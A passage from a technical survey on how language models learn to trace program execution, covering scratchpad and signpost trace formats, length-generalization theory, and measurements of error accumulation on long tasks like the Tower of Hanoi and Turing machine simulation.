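The ranking reversed on long runs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used nine inputs between 1 and 4,000 for each of two programs, a four-bit binary counter and a function that counts the steps of the Collatz sequence (halve a number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1, until it reaches 1):

| Record of the run | Collatz | Binary counter |
|---|---|---|
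| None, direct answer | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Full scratchpad | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Compact scratchpad | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Dynamic scratchpad | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

On the largest input to the counter, the dynamic form produced 14,055 correct steps in a row. A history of that length couldn't fit within the models' 8,192-token limit, so erasing was necessary. However, the steps are very repetitive because four bits have only sixteen patterns. The same model also failed on the second-largest input.

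Meta's Code World Model applies the idea on a far larger scale. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), this 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces from over 120 million functions, among other sources. Its format lies between the full and the compact scratchpad. *Debugging code world models* (2026) gives the example of a function that receives x = 3 and sets y to x + 1. The state is `x: 3` after the call and `x: .., y: 4` after the next line, where the two dots mean that x hasn't changed. The trace repeats every variable's name but omits unchanged values, so the model still has to look back for the latest value, as in the diff constructions.

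Work in 2026 has mostly tried to put the same data in a form that is easier for models to learn from. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) uses a language model to turn recorded runs into plain English explanations. MIMIC, the method in *The Imitation Game* (2026), adds statements that report a program's state at a few meaningful points and builds the reasoning text around those reports. *ExecVerify* (2026) turns traces into questions about which line runs next or what value a variable has, and uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

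It is less clear whether learning to execute code makes a model better at other tasks. Nye and colleagues' best tracing model solved 54% of a set of programming problems, compared with 62% for the same model before trace training. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed traces into ordinary training for coding and found slight gains at best. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, had more success with a closely related task, checking whether C programs violate properties such as memory safety. They trained Qwen3-8B on the output of a tool that runs programs on symbols instead of concrete values. Neither this training nor a written chain of thought helped much alone, but with both, the 8-billion-parameter model found more violations than Qwen3-32B did without reasoning.

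### Training on single steps

If a system erases finished work, every step looks like a short, self-contained problem, and a model can be trained on single steps instead of whole runs. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained small models from scratch this way. The model reads one instruction from an external memory, writes new instructions back, and outputs the location of the next one. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, the model solved 92% of puzzles with 1 to 15 disks when the training data left out 5% of possible steps, and 41% when it left out half.

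Most of the failures were arithmetic errors in which the model miscalculated the number of the next instruction, usually when a disk number or instruction number was new to it. Futuhi and Sturtevant then replaced the numbered memory with a stack, so that the next instruction was always the one on top. After training on 85% of the distinct steps, the model solved every puzzle with up to 20 disks, the largest of which takes 1,048,575 moves.

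That is a very long run without an error, but each instruction names only a disk and some pegs, so at most a few hundred different instructions are possible. The training data also covered all 20 sizes. The experiment tests reliability over many steps, and the researchers leave length generalization to future work.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, come closest to the theory's universal Turing machine. Their model receives the program as part of its input, whereas in Hou and colleagues' experiment with random machines, the weights had to contain the rules of one machine. The programs are written in MicroPy, a tiny language they designed, which has conditions, function calls and mutable data but no built-in arithmetic.

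Every step in MicroPy is either a lookup, such as fetching the current value of a variable, or a rewrite, such as replacing an IF whose condition is true with its first branch. After each step, the rule from *PENCIL* deletes working that is no longer needed. There are finitely many kinds of step, so Xu and colleagues generated random, meaningless programs that cover all of them. To ensure that rare situations occurred often enough, they also chose particular arrangements of unfinished calls and built programs that lead to them.

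The model has 59.5 million parameters and trained for about a week on one machine with eight GPUs. No training program ran for more than 128 steps. The human-written test programs copy and flip bits, add and multiply binary numbers of up to ten digits, and check or solve small logic puzzles with up to four variables. The longest test run had 7,552 steps, about sixty times the training limit. Over all 252 test runs, the model predicted 224,708 steps without a wrong token.

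Since each step was right and a correct step always leads to the next input in the test, the complete runs would also have been right. This result is much stronger than Hou and colleagues' one-step test, which covered one machine at a time. The model had no trouble with new programs that were very different from the random ones in its training.

The sixtyfold extension, however, applies only to the number of steps, not to their size. The largest input for a single step had 2,197 tokens, well within the 4,096-token training window. Xu and colleagues state that they didn't test programs whose current data exceeds that window, and that their results don't establish correctness at arbitrary length. The vocabulary also has a fixed number of object names, which limits how much data a program can have at once. All the figures come from one training run.

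## Which trace formats can be learned on short inputs and extended to long ones

In the experiments on trained traces, the extension to longer inputs ranged from two extra digits to sixty times as many steps, but each experiment had a maximum test length. A proof can cover every length, but it requires an exact description of how a model learns, and nobody has one for the training of real language models. Kraus and colleagues instead prove, for an idealized learner, that no trace format with a fixed vocabulary works for every algorithm, but a format with an unlimited supply of labels does.

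### The idealized learner

The learner comes from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. For each window size n, it picks a Transformer that is about as simple as possible among those that correctly predict every text in a set of shorter ones. A simple model has few layers and attention heads, small weights, low precision, and little attention that depends on the positions of far-apart tokens. The learner also chooses only from models in which two positions affect each other through the distance between them, so a method works the same way wherever in the text the problem starts.

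Suppose some method of limited complexity is right at every length. The learner then never needs a more complicated one, and only finitely many different methods are that simple. Each wrong method fails at some length, so the learner rules out all of them once the training texts are long enough. After that, the method it chooses is also right on longer texts.

C-RASP programs describe methods of this kind, and still do when two tests on positions are added: whether one token is a fixed number of places before another, and where a position falls in a repeating cycle. Kraus and colleagues call the extended language C-RASP[Pos]. In real training, Transformers tend to extend to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP[Pos] program and to fail on tasks that provably have none. These results are the main reason to take the learner seriously, because ordinary training doesn't search for the simplest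 model. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* argues only that the usual starting weights favour weak attention between distant positions.

### What a fixed vocabulary rules out

Kraus and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP[Pos] program decides a yes-or-no problem by writing a trace of any length, the problem is in TC0. A single forward pass is also limited to TC0, so by this standard writing out steps adds much less power than the expressivity proofs suggest.

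In the proof, Alice has the input, and Bob, who can't see it, has to write the trace. At each step, the program chooses the next token from counts over the input and the trace so far. Each count is the sum of a count over the input and a count over the trace, and Bob can work out the trace's part himself. Alice therefore only has to send him one number for each counting expression in the program, plus the values of those expressions at the last few input positions, in case the program looks a fixed distance back.

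As in the palindrome argument, a message contains a fixed number of counts, so the number of possible messages is polynomial in the input length. A TC0 circuit can do Alice's counting, and a polynomial-size table can list Bob's final answer to every message.

The entries in that table may take enormous calculations to produce. The theorem is therefore consistent with the proof by Jiang and colleagues that C-RASP traces can recognize every computable language over a one-letter alphabet, where Bob can work out the whole input from a single count.

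Unlike the result on palindromes, the theorem also covers tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory. For example, unless TC0 = NC1, no C-RASP[Pos] trace can track five objects through lists of rearrangements of every length. A model with ideal weights can do this with one token per rearrangement, but it looks up the next rearrangement by its position in the list, and the learner's restrictions on positions rule out such long-distance lookups.

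For a problem outside TC0, the theorem shows only that some schedule of test lengths exists on which the learner fails for infinitely many n. Those lengths may grow very quickly, so a model might still handle inputs twice as long as those in training. The learner also covers only models with learned position vectors or none, although Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with rotary encoding and ALiBi, because C-RASP[Pos] can express Transformers that use them. The theorem assumes that the model reads the input and its whole trace, so it doesn't apply to systems that erase finished work. Hou and colleagues' results on addition and multiplication don't contradict the theorem, because both tasks are in TC0.

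### Copying and finding the last write

A trace that writes out the whole tape at every step has to copy it, and Hou and colleagues' theorem about such traces excludes tapes with repeated pieces of text. The proof with Alice and Bob shows why copying is a problem in general. Copying n arbitrary binary digits requires Alice to send n bits, but her messages contain only a constant multiple of log n bits.

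Diffs avoid copying, but then the model has to find the latest write to a cell. The simplest version of this problem is to decide whether a switch ends up on when the letter b turns it on, a turns it off and e does nothing. The order of the letters matters, since the switch ends up on after abe but off after bae. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that no C-RASP[Pos] program solves this at every length. The hard-attention constructions found the latest write by giving later positions a tiny advantage, but the learner's models can't do this over unlimited distances.

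Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, found a way round the problem while studying whether Transformers can learn to check plans, such as a list of moves for a robot that carries balls between rooms. In one example, a plan adds coloured balls to a bag and removes them. If the plan may add red balls when the bag already contains some, and "remove red" takes them all out, then whether any are left depends only on the last action on red. But if the plan may add red only when there is none and remove it only when there is some, the two actions alternate. A bag that starts without red then contains red exactly when additions outnumber removals, so counting is enough.

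Sarrof and colleagues prove that the idealized learner can extend plan checking to longer plans if every listed effect actually changes the state, as in many standard planning benchmarks. They also construct planning problems that lack this property and are equivalent to the switch. The learner cannot extend plan checking to longer plans for these problems.

### Signposts and logged changes

Kraus and colleagues apply the same idea to the tape of a Turing machine. Each entry in their trace gives the old and new symbols, as in 1→0, or the word "keep" if the step leaves the symbol unchanged.

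The model also needs to know which cell a change belongs to. For this, every cell has its own token, a signpost, and the signposts c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on continue without end. The input 1011 becomes

1 c₁ 0 c₂ 1 c₃ 1 c₄.

C-RASP doesn't cover an unlimited vocabulary, so the proof uses C*-RASP, an extension that Sarrof and colleagues designed for plans with new objects. A C*-RASP program can test only whether two signposts are equal or whether one comes a fixed number of places after the other in the order, not whether a token is a particular signpost such as c₄₁₇. The program therefore works the same way for every signpost, and the learner can extend it to cells further along the tape.

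Each machine step takes four tokens: the state, the signpost of the head's cell, a separator and the change. When the model reaches the separator, the state is two tokens back and the cell one token back. It works out the symbol in the cell by computing a balance for every symbol τ:

balance(τ) = [the cell started with τ] + (changes into τ) − (changes out of τ),

where the bracket is 1 or 0 as before, and the model counts only changes logged for that cell. Exactly one symbol has a balance of 1, and it is the one now in the cell. If a cell that started with 1 has the log 1→0, 0→1, 1→0, the balance of 1 is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the balance of 0 is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The order of the entries doesn't matter, so the model never has to find the latest one.

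The model then applies the rule table and writes the change, the new state and the next signpost. Since the head moves at most one cell, this signpost is either the previous one or one of its neighbours in the order.

### Steps 6 to 8 of the increment run

In the run of the increment machine on 1011, the first five steps change nothing, so their entries all end in "keep". The next three steps are:

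| Step | State | Signpost | Symbol at the start | Changes logged so far | Symbol now | Change that the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | carry | c₄ | 1 | none | 1 | 1→0 |
| 7 | carry | c₃ | 1 | none | 1 | 1→0 |
| 8 | carry | c₂ | 0 | none | 0 | 0→1 |

Written as text without the separators, this is "carry c₄ 1→0, carry c₃ 1→0, carry c₂ 0→1". Each entry records the state during the step, whereas the diffs record the state after it.

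The model then writes the state done, which stops the simulation, and reads out the tape from cell 1. Here the balances do some work, because three of the cells have changed:

| Cell | Symbol at the start | Changes logged | Balance of 1 | Balance of 0 | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 1 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c₂ | 0 | 0→1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| c₃ | 1 | 1→0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
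| c₄ | 1 | 1→0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |

Cell 5 doesn't occur in the input, so it counts as blank and the answer ends there, at 1100.

The eight steps take 32 tokens, whereas a trace of diffs takes eight. With several tapes, each entry needs a signpost and a change for every tape. The total length is at most

C × (number of tapes) × (steps + input length),

where C is the same constant for every machine. Kraus and colleagues conclude that the idealized learner can learn every function that a Turing machine computes, for any schedule of test lengths. The counter machines of Jiang and colleagues can take far longer than the Turing machine they imitate, whereas this trace grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

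### Small models trained on short problems

Kraus and colleagues trained Transformers with 25 million parameters from scratch on three tasks to see whether ordinary training also benefits. They trained the models on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60.

A model can compute parity with either of two traces. On the input 0010100, the usual trace writes the running parity after every bit, with E for even and O for odd: E E O O E E E. To write the fifth letter, the model has to find the fifth bit, and nothing in the text marks it. The other trace starts with E and writes a new letter only when the parity flips, which gives E O E. The model alternates between the two letters until it has written one more than there are 1s in the input, which takes only counting. In experiments, models with this trace stayed accurate at twice the training length, and models with the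 usual one failed.

The second task was to evaluate Boolean formulas. The plain trace lists the values of all the subformulas in order. The signpost version gives a number to every value and operator in the input, in the order of evaluation, and puts the numbers of each operator's operands in front of it. The model can then look up each operand by number, and it extended to longer formulas much better than with the plain trace.

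In the third task, models followed five objects through a list of swaps between five boxes. With signposts on the swaps and boxes, they generalized to inputs about 1.7 times the training length. Logging only the objects that enter and leave each box improved length generalization further.

A simpler version with only two kinds of object shows why both devices help. Kraus and colleagues looked for the first mistake in each failed trace. Signposts greatly reduced the number of swaps the model miscopied. But on long problems, models with signposts alone still made many mistakes updating the boxes, while these mistakes stayed rare when the trace logged changes. The two kinds of error match the two obstacles in the theory.

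The reported curves show better-than-typical runs. Each task and format was tested with seven random seeds and three training settings, and the curves come from the three seeds that did best on validation problems that included the longer lengths. The swap task also needed extra weight on mistakes in important tokens such as the signposts. When the training length rose to 50, only one run on that task extended to longer problems. Kraus and colleagues suspect that these models needed more training.

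The signposts weren't new at test time because the numbering of each training problem started at a random point, so a short problem might use signposts 40 to 55. The Boolean model trained to length 30 used up to 65 signposts. This method is reasonable, but it requires choosing a maximum problem length before training.

### The same formats in prompts

Kraus and colleagues also tested the formats on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, without further training. The prompts contained five worked examples and used ordinary numbers as signposts. The numbered format generally gave better results on Boolean formulas and swaps of length 10 to 30, and it helped most on the longest problems. Without the numbers, some models did worse than random guessing on long problems because they stopped following the trace format.

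In the test of logged changes, the models read a short program that assigns numbers to variables and gave the final values without any reasoning. Comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" after each reassignment made all three models much more accurate. But this is weak evidence that the models count changes. In the paper's example, no variable gets more than two values, so a model can succeed by preferring the line with a comment. Someone also has to run the program first to write the comments.

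### How many signposts a real window needs

Real models have a limited vocabulary, but Kraus and colleagues reply that the context window is limited too. In their format, each input symbol takes two tokens and each machine step takes four, so a text of N tokens can mention at most about N/2 different cells. A vocabulary with N/2 signposts is therefore enough for every problem that fits into a window of N tokens.

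A window of a million tokens therefore needs 500,000 signposts, more than twice the size of the 200,000-token vocabulary in the earlier example. Each signpost has to occur in training often enough for the model to learn its place in the order. A larger window also requires a new vocabulary, so the result concerns a family of growing models in the sense of Cui and colleagues.

Writing the signposts in digits would keep the vocabulary small. Six digits can label a million cells, which may be enough in practice. But a fixed number of digits gives only finitely many labels, and by the negative theorem no scheme with a fixed vocabulary can cover every length for problems outside TC0.

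The formats of the previous section contain something like signposts. Index hints label matching digits, and TAIL assigns a number to each item of a list. Kraus and colleagues describe signposts as a generalization of index hints and offer the theorem to explain why the hints work. Logging changes is the hard part in practice, because for many real problems it isn't obvious what the cells are or what counts as a change.

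### Learning at a single length

Other theories of learning from traces make different assumptions, and several are much more optimistic. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even linear models can learn any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if the training data contains suitable traces.

The model has a separate linear classifier for each position of the trace, which scores the possible next tokens using all the earlier ones. Choosing the highest-scoring token is the only nonlinear step, and it is enough to compute a threshold gate, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. The trace can therefore evaluate a whole circuit with one token per gate, and every polynomial-time Turing machine has a polynomial-size circuit for each input length. Learning is easy because each token of a training trace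 is a labelled example for one linear classifier.

This explains well why traces make learning easier. Gradient-based methods need about 2ⁿ steps to learn the parity of an unknown subset of n bits from answers alone, but the linear model can learn it efficiently with about log n intermediate tokens. Malach also trained an attention-free network with 775 million parameters on four-digit multiplication, and it got 96.9% of held-out problems exactly right.

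The theorem fixes both the input length and the trace length in advance. If the trace has T tokens, the model has no weights for token T + 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about longer inputs. The experiment also kept every problem the same length by padding some numbers with leading zeros.

### Hiding the earlier states

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give any information about the answer. For the parity of k out of n bits, where k is at most n/2, the globality degree is k. If the trace writes out the running parity, each step needs only two tokens, the next bit and the last result. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary Transformers can learn a task efficiently only if its globality degree stays constant as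 the input grows, and they prove one direction for a variant of a graph problem.

A model may fail to extend a trace to greater lengths even when each step is easy. In one experiment, the model had to decide whether two points in a network of 24 lie on the same ring, and its trace walked round the ring from one of them. The walk took six steps in training and twelve in the test, on networks of the same size. The model learned the training problems perfectly but failed the test, because it had also learned how long a walk should be.

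An inductive scratchpad fixes this problem by showing the model only the question and the latest state of the calculation, with positions renumbered as if the trace had just begun. All steps then look alike, so the model only has to learn how to get from one state to the next. Models trained this way handled the longer walks.

With this approach, the model doesn't have to search for the latest write, because only one state is visible. Like the dynamic scratchpad and traces with erasing, it assumes that the question and the latest state determine the next state. Copying is still a problem if the state is large. Abbe and colleagues also don't prove that the learned step stays correct on longer inputs.

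### Rewriting the whole text with tags

Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, give a test for whether a trace format leaves the next step ambiguous. In their models, each step rewrites the entire text into a new text of the same length. A format is (n, r)-consistent if at most n pieces of the current text, each r symbols long, determine each symbol of the next text. One piece must surround that symbol's position, and the others may be anywhere.

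Adding the first column of 123 + 567 gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The next digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so the relevant pieces are 123, 567 and the area around the carry. The same three pieces appear at the same stage of 12342 + 45678, where the next digit is 2 because 4 + 7 + 1 = 12. A model that has learned from the pieces would write a 9 there. Xiao and Liu therefore add a second line with the tags I and J under the digits to add and K under the place for the result. The tagged pieces never lead to conflicting answers, so the format is (3, 3)-consistent.

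They prove that for every (n, r)-consistent format there is a Transformer with n layers that is right at every length. This is a statement about expressivity, and the paper says explicitly that it doesn't guarantee that training finds the weights. Their experiments were nevertheless very successful. The table sets them beside those of Abbe and colleagues:

| Work | Task | Longest problems in training | Longest problems solved |
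|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues | Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits |
| Abbe and colleagues | Addition, random spaces between digits | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Abbe and colleagues | Addition, random tokens and shifted numbers | 4 digits | 26 digits |
| Xiao and Liu | Parity | 7 bits | 99 bits |
| Xiao and Liu | Addition | 7 digits | 20 digits |
| Xiao and Liu | Multiplication | 5 digits | 10 digits |
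| Xiao and Liu | Arithmetic modulo 7 | 19 symbols | 99 symbols |

Xiao and Liu report 100% accuracy on all four of their tasks in the table, although errors appeared in some tests on still longer problems. The vocabulary was fixed, and arithmetic modulo 7 is outside TC0 unless TC0 = NC1. The result is still consistent with the negative theorem, which is about models that append one token at a time. Here an unchanged symbol stays in its place, so the model never has to search for what to copy. The method requires a special architecture and a set of tags that a person designs for each task, and division needs twelve lines of text.

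### A proof for gradient descent

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to real training, because it proves that gradient descent finds weights that also work on inputs longer than those in training. The task is to track a state through a list of actions. The input links variables in a chain, such as b = g(a), c = h(b), where g and h are actions, and the trace lists the value of each variable in turn. To find the next value, the model has to look up the clause that contains the variable it has just written.

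Each variable occurs only once in the chain, so its name can mark a position there. As in the positive theorem of Kraus and colleagues, the vocabulary must grow, because the proof lets the number of variable names go to infinity. The model has a single layer and no position encoding. The feed-forward network first learns to apply one action. It is then frozen while the attention weights learn to find the right clauses in chains of two steps. Most of the attention matrix is fixed at zero from the start, so training changes only the parts that can match variable names.

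How far the result extends depends on the actions. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with rotations of a dial, training on chains of one and two steps is enough for chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If the actions are permutations of several objects and the state is the position of one object, the proof guarantees success only on chains up to twice the training length.

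The researchers attribute this to clauses that are wrong but harmless. Many permutations send an object from place 1 to place 3, so a model that attends partly to the wrong clause may still get the right answer, and training does little to correct it. In a longer chain, this stray attention spreads over more clauses and causes mistakes. Their experiments confirmed the difference, but the share of harmless clauses can't be the whole explanation, because it was similar in both tasks. A random permutation of five objects gives the right next place one time in five, and a random rotation of a six-position dial does so one time in six.

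Self-training can overcome the limit. The model solves chains twice as long as those it has trained on, then trains on its own solutions. Huang and colleagues prove that each round doubles the length the model can handle, and their experiments with permutations of five objects showed the same steady extension. The doubling stops when the chain runs out of variable names.

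## Errors in long traces produced by current models

A model can know the right rule and still misapply it now and then. One slip is enough to spoil a trace, because every later step builds on the wrong state. If each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, a run of T steps contains no mistake with probability

(1 − e)^T ≈ exp(−e · T).

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
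|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

The last column is the number of moves in a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, since n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. To have an even chance of completing T steps without a mistake, a model needs a per-step error rate e below about 0.69/T, which is 7 in 10 million for this puzzle. Incrementing a 1,000-digit number of 1s takes 2,002 machine steps, so a model that errs once in a thousand steps would get it right about 13% of the time.

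The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. A model that writes freely can notice a wrong line and redo it. If it catches nine mistakes in ten, the effective error rate falls to a tenth of e, and a run of 1,000 steps with e = 0.001 succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. A trace that contains only diffs has no room for these corrections. The formula also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the steps, which several experiments contradict.

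### Puzzles of growing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured how reasoning models perform as puzzles get larger. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, and checked every move with a simulator. They collected 25 answers per model and puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens each.

On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5 disks (31 moves) almost every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and soon fell to nearly zero. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

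Accuracy falls suddenly partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate of 0.3% per move would give 91% accuracy for 5 disks, 46% for 8 and 5% for 10. But the positions of the first mistakes don't fit a constant rate. On 8 disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40, which suggests an error rate of about 2.5%. At that rate, only 46% of 5-disk solutions would be right. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10 disks.

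Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment counted output limits as reasoning failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they did so to keep the answer short. Shojaee and colleagues then removed the sizes above 12 disks. The objection doesn't explain the collapse at 8 disks, where the full solution takes about 2,550 tokens and the first error is a wrong move in the middle of the list.

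Lawsen's other objection, that the original experiment counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures, was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition that, for a boat that holds k people, the puzzle is solvable only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. The revised Apple paper keeps only the cases below six pairs. Most models already failed at three pairs, which take 11 crossings.

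Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse, by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. The model still collapsed, at 8 disks. With sampling it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsing at 9.

These scores come from models that date from early 2025 or before, but newer models show the same pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the design to nine puzzles and to models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, and again found abrupt drops. They argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning would degrade gradually, so abrupt drops are evidence of brittle heuristics. That inference is weak, because an accumulation of small errors can also produce an abrupt drop.

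### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent errors fits measured accuracy poorly. In their alternative, attention is slightly off at every token, and these deviations point in similar directions because the tokens resemble each other. The total deviation then grows in proportion to the length c of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once it crosses a threshold. The accuracy depends on two numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 their formula reduces to

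accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r · c²)).

The two formulas give very different curves even if they agree at one length. Suppose both give 90% at length 100:

| Length of the task | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 81% | 44% |
| 400 | 66% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 2% |

Noise alone is enough to make accuracy stay near 100% and then fall quickly, a pattern that looks like a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks included reversing lists, multiplying, and writing the first c moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm in the prompt. The formula fit well in almost every case but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different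 methods at different lengths. When the prompt forced one method, the formula fit again.

The evidence supports the shape of the curve better than the mechanism, because a version with unrelated deviations fits about as well with larger values of q. The explanation does suggest a remedy that worked. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the digits of a number as terms of a polynomial, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

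They also see an advantage in writing steps as tokens instead of passing vectors along, as latent reasoning does. Choosing a token rounds a slightly wrong vector to an exact symbol, so small enough deviations disappear before the next step, a correction that latent reasoning lacks.

### Simulating Turing machines

Puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi are probably familiar from training data. Random machines avoid this problem because a model can only follow the rules it is given. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced TMBench, a benchmark that uses tag systems, which are related to queue machines. At each step, a tag system reads the first symbol of a string, appends the text its rule gives for that symbol, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested.

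In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) generated 116 random Turing machines with 2 to 8 states, starting tapes of 8 to 64 symbols, and runs of 8 to 128 steps. For each step, they prompted the model to find the state and the symbol, look up the rule and write out the new tape. A program compared the tape with the correct one and stopped the run at the first mistake.

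Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 steps for all four models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did best, but from step 60 on, fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct. Lima and colleagues describe this as predicting a correct transition only about 25% of the time, which understates the model's accuracy because their measure counts runs with no mistakes so far. A rate of 25% after 60 steps corresponds to about 97.7% accuracy per step. At that accuracy, a model would almost never complete a thousand steps without a mistake. By comparison, when Hou and colleagues trained each model on a single machine, the models made almost no errors on individual steps.

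Each model ran every machine twice, once with the whole conversation in view and once with only the instructions, the rules and the current tape. The current tape contains everything a correct step needs, but the models did better with the history, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 with full history completed runs of 128 steps. Lima and colleagues suspect that earlier worked steps serve as examples. Every call resends the history, which raised the average cost of Gemini's runs from $0.61 to $1.71. Apart from temperature and seed, the models ran on default settings, so higher reasoning settings might give better results.

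### Running code by hand

Predicting what a program prints is a more practical version of the same test. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) collected 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. For each case, models without tools predicted the output of a short run and a longer run of the same program. On the longer run, they also predicted the values of selected variables at a point inside a loop and right after the loop. The table gives accuracy in percent.

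| Model and setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
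| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The gap between the reasoning settings is consistent with the theory that written steps add computational power, although providers define these settings differently. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Some long runs can be answered without tracing every step. One program loops over a string of 0s and 1s and adds to a running total. Its short input has 5 symbols, and its long input repeats 01 for 1,002 symbols and gives the output 251,502. The amounts added follow a pattern, so the total can be calculated as 500 × 501 + 2 × 501. Shortcuts like this may explain some of the 147 Python comparisons in which a model got the short run wrong and the long run right; the reverse happened in 528. Questions about several variables at once leave less room for shortcuts, but they also require more values and a special format, so the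 lower scores don't measure tracing alone.

Current models still almost always fail on some programs. Given 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a library for network calculations, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the others answered none.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested 14 models on short Python functions and found that, except with Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell as a run passed through more branch decisions.

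Training on execution data improves tracing. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained the Code World Model on Python traces and records of agents' work in software environments, between its general training and its final fine-tuning. According to the 2026 benchmark paper, a test that isolated the effect of the Python traces on an 8-billion-parameter version found that they raised accuracy in predicting the outputs of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%, but left the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, practically unchanged (18.6% and 18.4%).

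Long loops are also a problem for such training, because a record of every step can be enormous. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* drops runs with more than 10,000 events and lets the plain-English version of a trace summarize a long loop in a sentence. Shorter traces leave fewer chances for error, but a summary can't be checked step by step.

### Carrying numbers through 196 calls

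*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested state tracking separately from arithmetic. The task was to compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a 128-bit code through 64 rounds of calculation. Simple tools did the arithmetic exactly, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four 32-bit numbers from call to call.

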